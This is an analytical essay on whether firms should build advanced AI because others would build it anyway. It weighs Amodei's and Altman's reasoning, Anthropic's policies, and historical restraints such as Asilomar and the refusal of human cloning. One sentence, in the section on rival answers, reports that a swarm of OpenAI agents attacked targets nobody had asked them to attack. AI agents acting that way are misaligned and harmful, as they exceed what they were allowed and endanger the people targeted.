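# Whether to Build a Transformative Technology or Only How: The Argument That Refusing Leaves Control to Others

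## The question and the argument for building

People who develop a powerful technology must decide whether to build it at all and how to build it well. Both questions are hardest for a transformative technology, one that people expect to change society as a whole and not only one market. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are the standard examples from the last century, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the one developers argue about most openly today. In these fields, some people who feared where the work might lead did it anyway, often arguing that others would do it regardless and that by refusing they would only lose their say in the result. This is the argument for building, which holds that a conscientious firm should build a risky technology because others will build it anyway and refusing would leave them in control.

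In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that he entered the field in 2014 hoping AI would speed up medical research. He came to see that it would also bring serious risks, and faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" (Amodei, 2026). He concluded in part that the question is "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how* we should do so".

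Suppose a company plans an AI model that knows enough biology to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The question of how to build it covers the safeguards that block dangerous requests, the tests of those safeguards, the choice of customers, and the company's readiness to hold the model back if a test goes badly. The question of whether to build it is whether the company, or anyone, should train a model with that knowledge at all. A company can handle the safeguards very well and still have been wrong to train the model, and someone who thinks nobody should train it will not care much how good the safeguards are.

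Amodei connects the question of whether to build AI to the question of how by arguing that the probability of disaster depends on what developers do. It depends, he holds, on which safeguards they put in place, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that people used to ask him about AI as if building it were a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In that case, one could decide whether to build it by weighing that probability times the harm against the benefits, and the builder's conduct would hardly matter. If Amodei is right, nobody can settle whether to build AI without some idea of how people will build it. It also matters who builds it, because a careful firm and a careless one will create different levels of risk. Amodei still leaves open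 the option of not building, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it is possible to build AI safely.

### Two statements of the argument

A worried person could accept that careful builders lower the risk and still prefer that no one build powerful AI. The argument for building therefore also needs the claim that others will build it anyway. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He thinks the recipe is too simple to keep from spreading, since such systems almost emerge by themselves once someone combines enough data with enough computing power. He wrote that their creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He then extends the claim to countries, arguing that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement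 or by law, authoritarian states would carry on. He sees no way to make them stop.

Sam Altman had reasoned in much the same way eleven years earlier, when he headed the start-up investor Y Combinator. He emailed Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the message from the court file of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, Altman answered "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world, start-up-style pay for the staff, and support for all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The two men later founded OpenAI with several others, and Anthropic's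 founders came out of OpenAI.

The email makes most of the argument in a few sentences: AI is coming, the likely first builder is the wrong one, so a better one should get there first. Altman does not say what is wrong with Google or estimate whether a new laboratory would make it hurry.

Another exchange, from June 2015, suggests that the founders put the decision to build ahead of public discussion of limits. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggests holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory is under way, then releasing it as his thoughts on "what sort of constraints the world needs". Musk agrees. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, says the whole industry moved quickly from debating whether to launch AI products at all to launching them and talking about "responsible AI". This is an observers' summary with no measurements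 behind it, but Ethics Unwrapped also quotes an earlier description of the same pattern by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning has seven steps.

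1. Someone will build the technology, whoever refuses.
2. If this firm refuses, others will do much the same work nearly as soon, so its refusal changes little.
3. Those who build can steer how the technology turns out, and those who refuse cannot.
4. This firm would use its influence better than whoever would take its place.
5. By joining, the firm does not worsen the race by more than its influence improves the outcome.
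6. So the firm can expect a better outcome if it builds than if it refuses.
7. So the firm may build. On a stronger reading, it ought to.

The argument's first premise is inevitability. It is easily confused with the next premise, replaceability, which is the degree to which others would do the same work if one person or firm did not. Either can be true without the other. A technology might be certain to arrive eventually even if one brilliant laboratory's refusal would delay it by ten years. Conversely, any single firm might be easy to replace even though the whole field could stop if everyone in it agreed to. Amodei asserts both premises in January, citing rival companies for replaceability, and the simplicity of the recipe and the behaviour of authoritarian states for inevitability. By saying "nearly as fast", he concedes that a refusal would delay the field somewhat, and the question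 is how much.

The first two steps of the argument show at most that refusing is futile, which is no reason to join in. Steps 3 and 4, the influence premise and the better-hands premise, supply reasons to build. Under the influence premise, the reason is that a builder can do something about the risk that an outsider cannot. Anthropic relies partly on its sales for this influence. *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it intends its AI model Claude to have, describes commercial success as central to the company's mission because it pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company more weight in policy and industry norms. Amodei adds the idea of a "race to the top", competition in which one firm's safety practices push rivals to match them.

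The better-hands premise requires the firm to be better than the one that would otherwise hold its place, not merely well-intentioned. Other firms must be able to build what it can, or its refusal would matter a great deal, but they must be unlikely to behave as well, or its joining would make no difference.

Step 5 is there because joining creates risks of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if a careful firm stays out. If it joins, its example and research reduce the risk from everyone else to 6 points, and its own models add 2, for a total of 8. The counterfactual difference, meaning the gap between what happens if an agent acts and what would have happened otherwise, is 2 points in favour of building. But if the firm's entry also makes its rivals hurry, and that adds 3 points, the total is 11 and the firm should have stayed out, even though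 its intentions and safeguards are the same. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty, writing that a company in the lead can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

The argument depends on counting the total danger rather than only the firm's own contribution to it. In the favourable case, the firm's contribution rises from nothing to 2 points while the total falls, so a firm that looked only at its own contribution would refuse to build. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding idea in terms of the total, as reducing the overall risk from AI compared with what it would be if the company did not exist.

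Anthropic moved its safety rules toward the same reasoning in 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that approach because "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The company now lists what it expects to do regardless of others separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second, longer list alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, another justification was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that its models had reached a higher capability threshold, since doing so would trigger very burdensome requirements or even a pause.

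Between steps 6 and 7, the subject changes from what will happen to what a firm may do. That move requires a moral principle, such as that an act is right if no alternative has better expected consequences. Such views are called consequentialist, and many people reject them. The conclusion could also be either that building is permissible or that it is required. An engineer who declines to take part does nothing wrong if building is merely permissible, but is at fault if it is required, because stepping aside hands the work to someone worse. Altman's email and Anthropic's constitution are both worded as comparisons, about what would be good or better, and neither makes clear which conclusion is meant.

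### Three versions

People who use the argument do not all fear the same replacement, and the steps bear different weight depending on who it is.

In the commercial version of the argument, a company that refuses to build loses the market to rivals. Faisal Hoque, who has spent three decades bringing new technology into large companies and government agencies, criticizes AI executives but accepts that this pressure is real. In *Stop calling it inevitable*, he reports that he has felt it at first hand and that the cost of falling behind "is not imaginary". By itself, this is a reason of self-interest. If one firm refuses and another sells the same product, the refuser's shareholders are worse off, but it is not obvious that anyone else is. The commercial version becomes a moral argument only when the firm adds that its place in the market matters to other people, as Anthropic does when it ties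 its revenue to its mission. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, came close to the purely commercial version when he explained the company's new safety policy to Time. PC Gamer quotes him as saying he did not feel that it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the geopolitical version, a hostile state builds the technology first if the firm refuses. A domestic ban would not address this worry, because the laws of the firm's own country would not bind that state. Amodei relies on this version in January and again in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to which the November essay is the sequel. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells data and AI software to the American military, takes a similar line on weapons. In a March interview with Fortune (2026), he put his view as a conditional that began "If we knew China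 and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". He has also made a stronger argument, in a statement to a United States Senate forum, urging the country to seize its first-mover advantage in military AI "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries". This is a direct case that the technology is worth having, and it differs from the argument for building because it does not depend on what happens if one refuses.

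The protective version of the argument is that refusing to build lets careless developers set the standards for everyone. Anthropic states it most fully. In its constitution, the company acknowledges that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to a pause in its scaling policy. If one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

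Altman's email is closest to the protective version, but OpenAI's founders worried more about control than carelessness. In September 2017, two years after OpenAI began, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Sutskever and Brockman added that the structure Musk was asking for could give Musk himself "unilateral absolute control" over the AGI, so the founders were by then applying the better-hands question to one another.

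Most real statements of the argument mix its commercial, protective and geopolitical versions, but it helps to separate them because they call for different answers. A law that bound every developer in one country would remove much of the commercial reason to build and a good part of the protective one, but not the geopolitical one. Anthropic makes a similar point about the protective version in its scaling policy, where it names third-party governance of all relevant frontier developers as the likely best way to carry out its recommendations.

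Some reasons for building AI do not depend on who else would build it. In November, Amodei gave three grounds for thinking it undesirable to stop or pause AI: authoritarian states must not get it first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. Only the first concerns what others would do. Someone convinced by the other two would want AI even if no one else could make it. The argument that refusing leaves control to others is addressed to people who are less sure, and who might well hold off if everyone else did. Anthropic places itself partly in this group. It writes in its constitution that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that its own strategy is a bet that taking part is better than abstaining in the world as it is.

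### The rival answers

Those who reject the argument have three main alternatives. A person or firm can refuse unilaterally, leaving others free to build. Google did this in 2018 when, after protests by its employees, it declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI programme; Palantir took the work on, as Fortune (2026) recounts. A whole field or state can refuse together through an agreement, a norm or a law, which is what people usually mean by a ban. A ban can be temporary, like the six-month pause on the most powerful models that more than 1,000 technologists and researchers called for in an open letter of March 2023. Developers can also keep building but deliberately slow the growth of the technology's capabilities, without halting it, so that safeguards can catch up. Amodei calls this pacing. Supporters of a ban deny that the technology is bound to arrive. A lone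 refuser need not deny this, but may doubt that the firm would have much influence, that it is in better hands than its rivals, or that a better outcome would make the work right.

Pacing is an unusual rival to the argument, since a firm can accept all seven steps and still favour it. Amodei came to support it during 2026. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" and hoped at most for a slight moderation, which he thought the democracies could manage if they kept advanced chips from their adversaries. By September he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In November he outlined legislation and announced some first voluntary steps by Anthropic,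 but he still held that stopping was neither feasible nor desirable.

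## Whether a technology arrives no matter who refuses

The inevitability premise is the claim that someone will build the technology no matter who refuses. People hold stronger and weaker versions of it. "Will build" may mean within a year or two or within the next few centuries, and "no matter who refuses" may cover one firm or every firm and government able to do the work. To justify building, a conscientious firm needs the version with an early date, because a technology that would otherwise take decades leaves time to make it safer. The firm also needs some reason to think that a collective refusal, by a whole field or state, would fail or never happen. Otherwise, it could work for that refusal instead of building.

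The general outlook behind the premise is technological determinism, which Eisikovits (2024) describes in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* as the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, thinks this belief misleads people about AI. He points out that AI companies profit if the public thinks their product is inevitable, which is a good reason to check the claim but not evidence against it. As a counterexample, he cites smartphones. Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life for about fifteen years, until school districts began to ban phones as data emerged on the harm to teenagers. But that reversal concerns how people use a technology they already have, so it offers little comfort to someone who fears that a dangerous technology will exist at all.

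### Inventions with several inventors

The classic evidence for inevitability is that several people often make the same invention independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), two Columbia University sociologists, listed 148 such inventions and discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, recounts that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors", they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They thought an invention became inevitable only once its preconditions were in place, and that nobody could know it in advance.

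In 1961, the sociologist of science Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku blog *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was the English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until others made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Knowledge and tools are very hard to remove once they exist, but investigators can agree to turn their attention elsewhere.

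In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley applied the same idea to inventions people remember as strokes of genius. He writes that two or more teams working independently have produced almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. Others were experimenting along the same lines as James Watt when he patented his steam engine. Lemley adds that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who invented the technology independently.

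Lemley also explains why this happens. Many inventors respond to the same demand, or to the same change in supply, as when better batteries make a whole class of portable devices practical. Most inventions are small steps from what came before, so people who have taken the same earlier steps are likely to take the next one at about the same time. The laws of physics also limit the number of possible solutions. Amodei's claim that the recipe for AI is too simple to contain is a similar explanation. If he is right, cheap computing makes AI practical, just as better batteries made portable devices practical.

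John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), argue that Lemley gets the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and several others. Lemley rejected their critique in *Lemley Responds* (2011), calling it full of personal attacks and oddities. Even if all his examples are correct, lists of simultaneous inventions leave out those that only one person made, so they cannot show how common simultaneous invention is.

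Rates of overlap are much lower in studies that start from a whole population of ideas. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, gathers several in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to their current result. Assuming that they were halfway through their projects on average, Clancy puts the risk over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit almost every finished model in a shared databank before they publish. In those records, more than one team had independently worked on the same problem for 2.9 per cent of proteins. American patent officials issued only 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million patents, or about 0.02 per cent.

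An idea with a small yearly chance of rediscovery can stay undiscovered for a long time. Suppose a scientist drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 3 per cent a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it falls to 12 per cent. Clancy uses 10 per cent to illustrate an important idea, because researchers crowd towards work they expect to matter. The most popular group of proteins in the databank drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

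Wars and closed borders are another test, because they separate scientists who would otherwise share their work. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to scientists on the other side fell by 85 per cent from its prewar level, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had already done a lot of work on problems like one that had stumped him for 20 years. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is robust, but that its details could easily have been different.

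AI belongs to the trunk if anything does, because thousands of researchers and investors already expect it to matter. One scientist's decision is therefore unlikely to keep it from arriving. The branches, including which kind of system comes first and how well people understand it by then, could still matter a great deal to anyone worried about risk. The larger gap in the evidence is that the rival inventors of the steamboat and the telephone were all trying to succeed, and nobody had asked them to hold off. Although their history is good evidence that a field does not depend on any one person, it is almost no help in predicting what happens when a field decides to stop.

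### The completion conjecture and its condition

Some defenders of inevitability rely on a broader claim about technology. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that progress in one area makes neglected problems elsewhere easier. Even if nobody funds work towards some capability, better instruments and theories will eventually open an indirect route to it, or make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. On this view, funding affects only when the capability arrives.

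The conjecture would hold whether people gained a capability next year or in 500 years, so it cannot support Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast".

Bostrom's conjecture also holds only on the condition that people keep working on technology. He explains this condition as the continuation of the "general techno-scientific enterprise", so a ban on one technology would not break it while the rest of science carried on, and the conjecture would still imply that the forbidden capability arrives. A permanent ban on one technology would therefore be a counterexample, and Bostrom says that there could be counterexamples. He writes that the conjecture would be false if some capability were too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people never developed a technology that they could have developed, even though research went on. Someone who cites the conjecture to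 prove that a ban must fail has therefore assumed that no such ban can last, which is the point in dispute.

Bostrom adds that gaining a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws and customs around them. Even someone who accepts the conjecture could therefore want a long delay. The ability to make a disease does much less harm if it arrives after researchers have developed a vaccine.

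### Fields that held back

Whether people can leave a feasible technology undeveloped is partly a historical question. The research group AI Impacts collects relevant cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others.

AI Impacts had investigated three cases in its collection *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last revised in October 2023. The first is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming, which the group values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments needed first. The second is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that reluctance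 to run them led to $1 trillion to $10 trillion in losses and 100,000 to a million deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The third is nuclear power, which some countries gave up at a cost of perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These are order-of-magnitude guesses, but they are evidence that people sometimes turn down very large rewards. Refusing is not always wise, since slow vaccine trials have led to lost lives. Some of these refusals also did not keep the technology out of the world. Italy and Germany turned against nuclear power while other countries kept building reactors. AI Impacts also names the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case of refusal that it has not yet investigated, and biologists have made several well-documented attempts to hold back their own field.

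The best-known pause in research began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In the early 1970s, he planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

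Laboratories generally observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous, and to hold off on the most dangerous ones for the time being. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, while private companies complied voluntarily. Compliance was generally good, but in 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene turned out to have used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. The agency relaxed its rules from the end of the decade as the feared accidents did not happen. After 1982,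 bacteria carrying a human gene were producing insulin for American patients.

Asilomar is an early example of what Amodei calls pacing, although people often cite it as proof that scientists can stop a technology. Most of the work stopped for well under a year, and the participants always meant to resume it. The episode still contradicts the belief that competition makes any slowdown impossible, because ambitious scientists in many countries stopped promising work when eleven colleagues asked them to.

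The refusal to pursue human reproductive cloning has lasted far longer. To clone an animal, scientists move the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, then place the resulting embryo in a womb. Researchers in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and that November UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, adopted a declaration against human reproductive cloning. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol for signature in January 1998, and Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. Governments could not agree on a worldwide treaty because they disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005 instead. The United States Congress debated a ban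 but did not pass one.

Despite these gaps, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed a birth in December 2002 but never proved it. This is partly because cloning is technically difficult. When Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, they had used dozens of surrogate mothers to produce two healthy animals. It is also because few people want a clone, since people who cannot conceive have other treatments and a clone gives no country an advantage over its rivals. Cloning is therefore good evidence that a refusal can last for decades under a patchwork of laws, but much weaker evidence that it can last against strong demand.

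Refusal has faced a harder test with heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. At an international summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. They could not enforce this. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child followed, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

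This breach did not lead to a rush of imitators, and no other births from edited embryos are publicly known. Other scientists condemned the experiment, some called for a global moratorium, and China made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. But pressure on the norm has since grown. In 2025, American start-ups raised money for research on editing embryos, while professional bodies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. A rogue scientist who edits three embryos wrongs three children and their families, but the rest of the world can restore the norm afterwards. Refusal would have to be nearly perfect if a single breach could cause a global disaster.

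The most recent refusal concerns mirror bacteria. All known life builds its proteins from amino acids of one handedness and its DNA from sugars of the other. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all these molecules reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards such a cell, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create one and that funders should not support the attempt unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. They thought such a cell was at least a decade away.

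Researchers then met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at the University of Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists now disagree mostly about where to draw the line. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and almost nobody wants to forbid them. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, is more contentious, since it would help drug makers but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. It is too early to call this refusal a success, because scientists gave up little by refusing to do something nobody can yet do. It will be clearer whether the agreement can hold if the last steps become easy.

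### How far AI resembles these cases

The refusals that have lasted, or look likely to, had several advantages. Relatively few people could do the work, and they knew one another and often depended on the same funders. A breach would be hard to hide for long because it would produce a child, or a cell that others could examine. There was little money to be made by going ahead. Agreement came early, before companies and their customers depended on the technology. Cloning had all of these advantages, but embryo editing is losing one of them as it becomes more profitable.

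It also helped that the prohibitions were narrow. Biologists could forgo cloned babies or mirror bacteria and keep almost everything else they wanted, including cloned animals and mirror-image drugs. Current proposals to ban superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, depend on whether anyone can define a similarly narrow prohibition for AI.

The condition for restraint that AI meets best is that few actors can build it. Only a handful of companies can afford the chips and data centres needed to train the most capable models, and they are easier to find than a biologist with an incubator. Amodei's hope of a slight slowdown depended on keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states. If that would work, then when those states get powerful AI depends on what other governments do. This weakens the idea that the invention of the transistor made powerful AI inevitable, though it doesn't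 refute his claim that those states will carry on developing it.

AI development is only partly visible. A data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, but an inspector cannot tell from outside what its owners are training. Researchers can also find better methods using far fewer machines, and that work is much harder to detect. An agreement would probably require control over chips and access to the companies, which no biological moratorium needed.

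Companies already earn a great deal from AI, whereas cloning offered little profit, and governments expect AI to matter in war. The people who refused biological technologies did not have to overcome a belief that the first country to succeed would dominate the rest. Eisikovits is sceptical of almost all other claims of inevitability, but he grants that the national-security argument has force. He objects that accepting it completely leads a country to favour an arms race over arms control and to neglect the chance to agree limits with its adversaries.

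Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that high profits may also be a weak point. Highly capable models need enormous investment, and investors will stop paying if they do not expect a return. Companies therefore have to keep releasing products, and the public could cut off the money by turning against them. A government paid for the first atomic bombs, so their builders did not need customers.

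The biologists agreed before their technology had spread, and the same approach to AI would mean a ban before the public has felt much harm. Sterri and Skjelbred, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, think that an early ban on deploying AI would be a temporary victory with weak popular support. They argue that research would continue during the ban, while investors waited for it to end and tried to turn public opinion against it. The undeployed systems would become harder to resist as they grew more capable. If the ban then failed, powerful models would arrive all at once in a world that had no experience of them.

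They propose instead that campaigners wait for rapid automation to put many people out of work, then channel the anger into an international ban on frontier research. This addresses the problem of weak support but gives up the advantage of acting early. It also requires campaigners to allow, and perhaps even hasten, the job losses that would cause the anger, which the two authors admit is "at the very least, ethically dubious". They prefer it to the proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to let AI accidents serve as warning shots, partly because serious accidents might come too late or not at all. Neither strategy has a precedent in the biological cases, where a small profession could act before most voters had heard of the problem.

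The historical record shows that people can sometimes stop a technology, but it does not settle whether a collective refusal of AI could work. There is reason to doubt that AI companies could repeat what biologists did by meeting for a few days in California. A lasting refusal of AI would have to hold against far greater rewards, probably with governments enforcing it, and there is no close historical example of that. The recombinant DNA case supports the less demanding goal of a pause or slowdown fairly well.

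### When belief in inevitability makes it true

The people estimating whether AI is inevitable are often the people building it, whereas the discussion so far has treated inevitability as a fact that a firm can estimate from outside. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

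Fisher and Severini, two Georgetown University scholars, trace the belief to the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 1983, Vinge asserted that technology would reach a point beyond which it would transform humanity, and that how this happened was "not important". Ten years later, he gave a mechanism, arguing that the advantage of getting there first would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get it. Fisher and Severini think this mechanism requires only that people believe the technology is coming. Suppose two companies both doubt that AGI is near. Neither has much reason to spend billions on it, and either could hold back. If both become convinced that it is coming whatever they do, even if nothing about the technology has changed, holding back seems pointless and being second seems dangerous, so both invest. Each then takes the other's investment as confirmation.

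The early history of OpenAI largely fits this pattern. Altman proposed the laboratory because he was almost certain that nobody could stop AI, and Anthropic's founders later left it to start another. When Amodei says in 2026 that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, those others include OpenAI, which exists partly because its founders had accepted the same argument. This does not prove that AI would have come much later without them, since Google was already working on it, but some of the evidence for the premise exists because people acted on it.

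Fisher and Severini also doubt that anyone can justify so much confidence. They argue that to be certain AGI is on its way, a person must be certain that intelligence does not require biology, that long historical trends will persist, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They cite economists who found that the productivity of research has been halving about every 13 years. Sceptics' forecasts have failed too. Theodore Modis, a well-known sceptic, predicted that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90. Fisher and Severini conclude that long-range forecasts rest on beliefs about history that no experiment can settle. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, which weakens doubts about whether current methods work at all. It is a weaker answer to their point about competition, because much of that advance came from spending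 that the belief in AGI's arrival had encouraged.

A firm can reply that none of this helps it decide, because it cannot change what its rivals believe. If they will build AGI because they think it is inevitable, then for this firm's purposes it is. A depositor in a bank run is in the same position. She may know that the bank is sound and the panic is self-fulfilling, but if other depositors are already queuing to withdraw their money, she will lose her savings by staying at home.

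The reply is partly right, and it is strongest for a small firm that nobody watches. A frontier developer is more like one of the bank's largest depositors, whose withdrawal makes the news. Rivals, investors and governments base their expectations partly on what its leaders say about whether anyone can stop. For example, Amodei's change of mind about slowing down changes what others can reasonably expect Anthropic to do, whether or not they follow. A company in that position can build because it expects others to, and still say publicly that it would stop if they stopped. Its rivals then learn that the race depends partly on them, which they would not learn from a claim that the technology is coming regardless.

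A government can change facts that a single company has to take as given, because it can bind every firm in its territory, control the sale of chips and negotiate with other states. Dotson (2015), writing about how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. If officials accept that a technology is inevitable because a company that cannot stop its rivals says so, they treat the limits on that company's power as limits on their own.

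## What happens when one firm refuses

The argument for building also depends on replaceability, the premise that one firm's refusal changes little. To test this premise, we would need to estimate how much of the firm's work others would take over and how long they would need.

### How much slower, and how much later

Suppose a field's progress depends on the total work its firms put in. When one firm stops, the field loses that firm's share, but rivals make up part of the loss by hiring its engineers, buying the chips it no longer needs, and winning over its customers and investors. What remains is the real effect of the refusal:

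net slowing = the firm's share of the work × (1 − the fraction rivals replace)

In an example with invented numbers, a firm that does 30 per cent of a field's work stops, and rivals replace two thirds of what it did. The field slows by 10 per cent (0.30 × 1/3). It would slow by 30 per cent if rivals replaced nothing, and by 3 per cent if they replaced nine tenths.

Suppose a field is three years from some dangerous capability, and one firm's refusal slows the field to nine tenths of its speed. The capability then takes 3 ÷ 0.9 years and arrives four months late. This assumes that rivals expand at once. If they need a year to hire people and set up machines, and the field works at 70 per cent of its original speed during that year, the delay grows to nearly seven months. A refusal therefore causes a longer delay when rivals are already short of engineers or chips.

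The fraction of the refuser's forgone work that other firms make up can be below zero or above one. It is below zero if the refusal leads a rival to cut back too, because the field then slows by more than the refuser's own share. It is above one if the refuser's engineers move to a rival with more computing power and get more done there, because the field then speeds up.

This calculation treats the field as a joint project to which every firm contributes. Companies that keep their methods secret work separately, more like runners in a race, and the technology arrives when the first one finishes. If the leader drops out, the delay equals its lead over the runner-up. If a firm further back drops out, the arrival date does not change, however much work that firm was doing.

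Amodei gave rough figures for these leads in November 2026, while explaining why Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading American company stopped permanently, one of its rivals would probably reach the same point within a few months. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would usually get there within a year, provided they kept up their pace. These figures roughly quantify the claim in his January essay that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast".

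The delay may not equal the lead, because the companies' progress is not independent. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Followers that depend on the leader in this way would slow down once it left, making the delay longer than the lead. The delay would be shorter than the lead if the leader's best people went straight to the runner-up. Amodei also has a stake in the estimate, since smaller leads weaken the case for Anthropic to stop alone.

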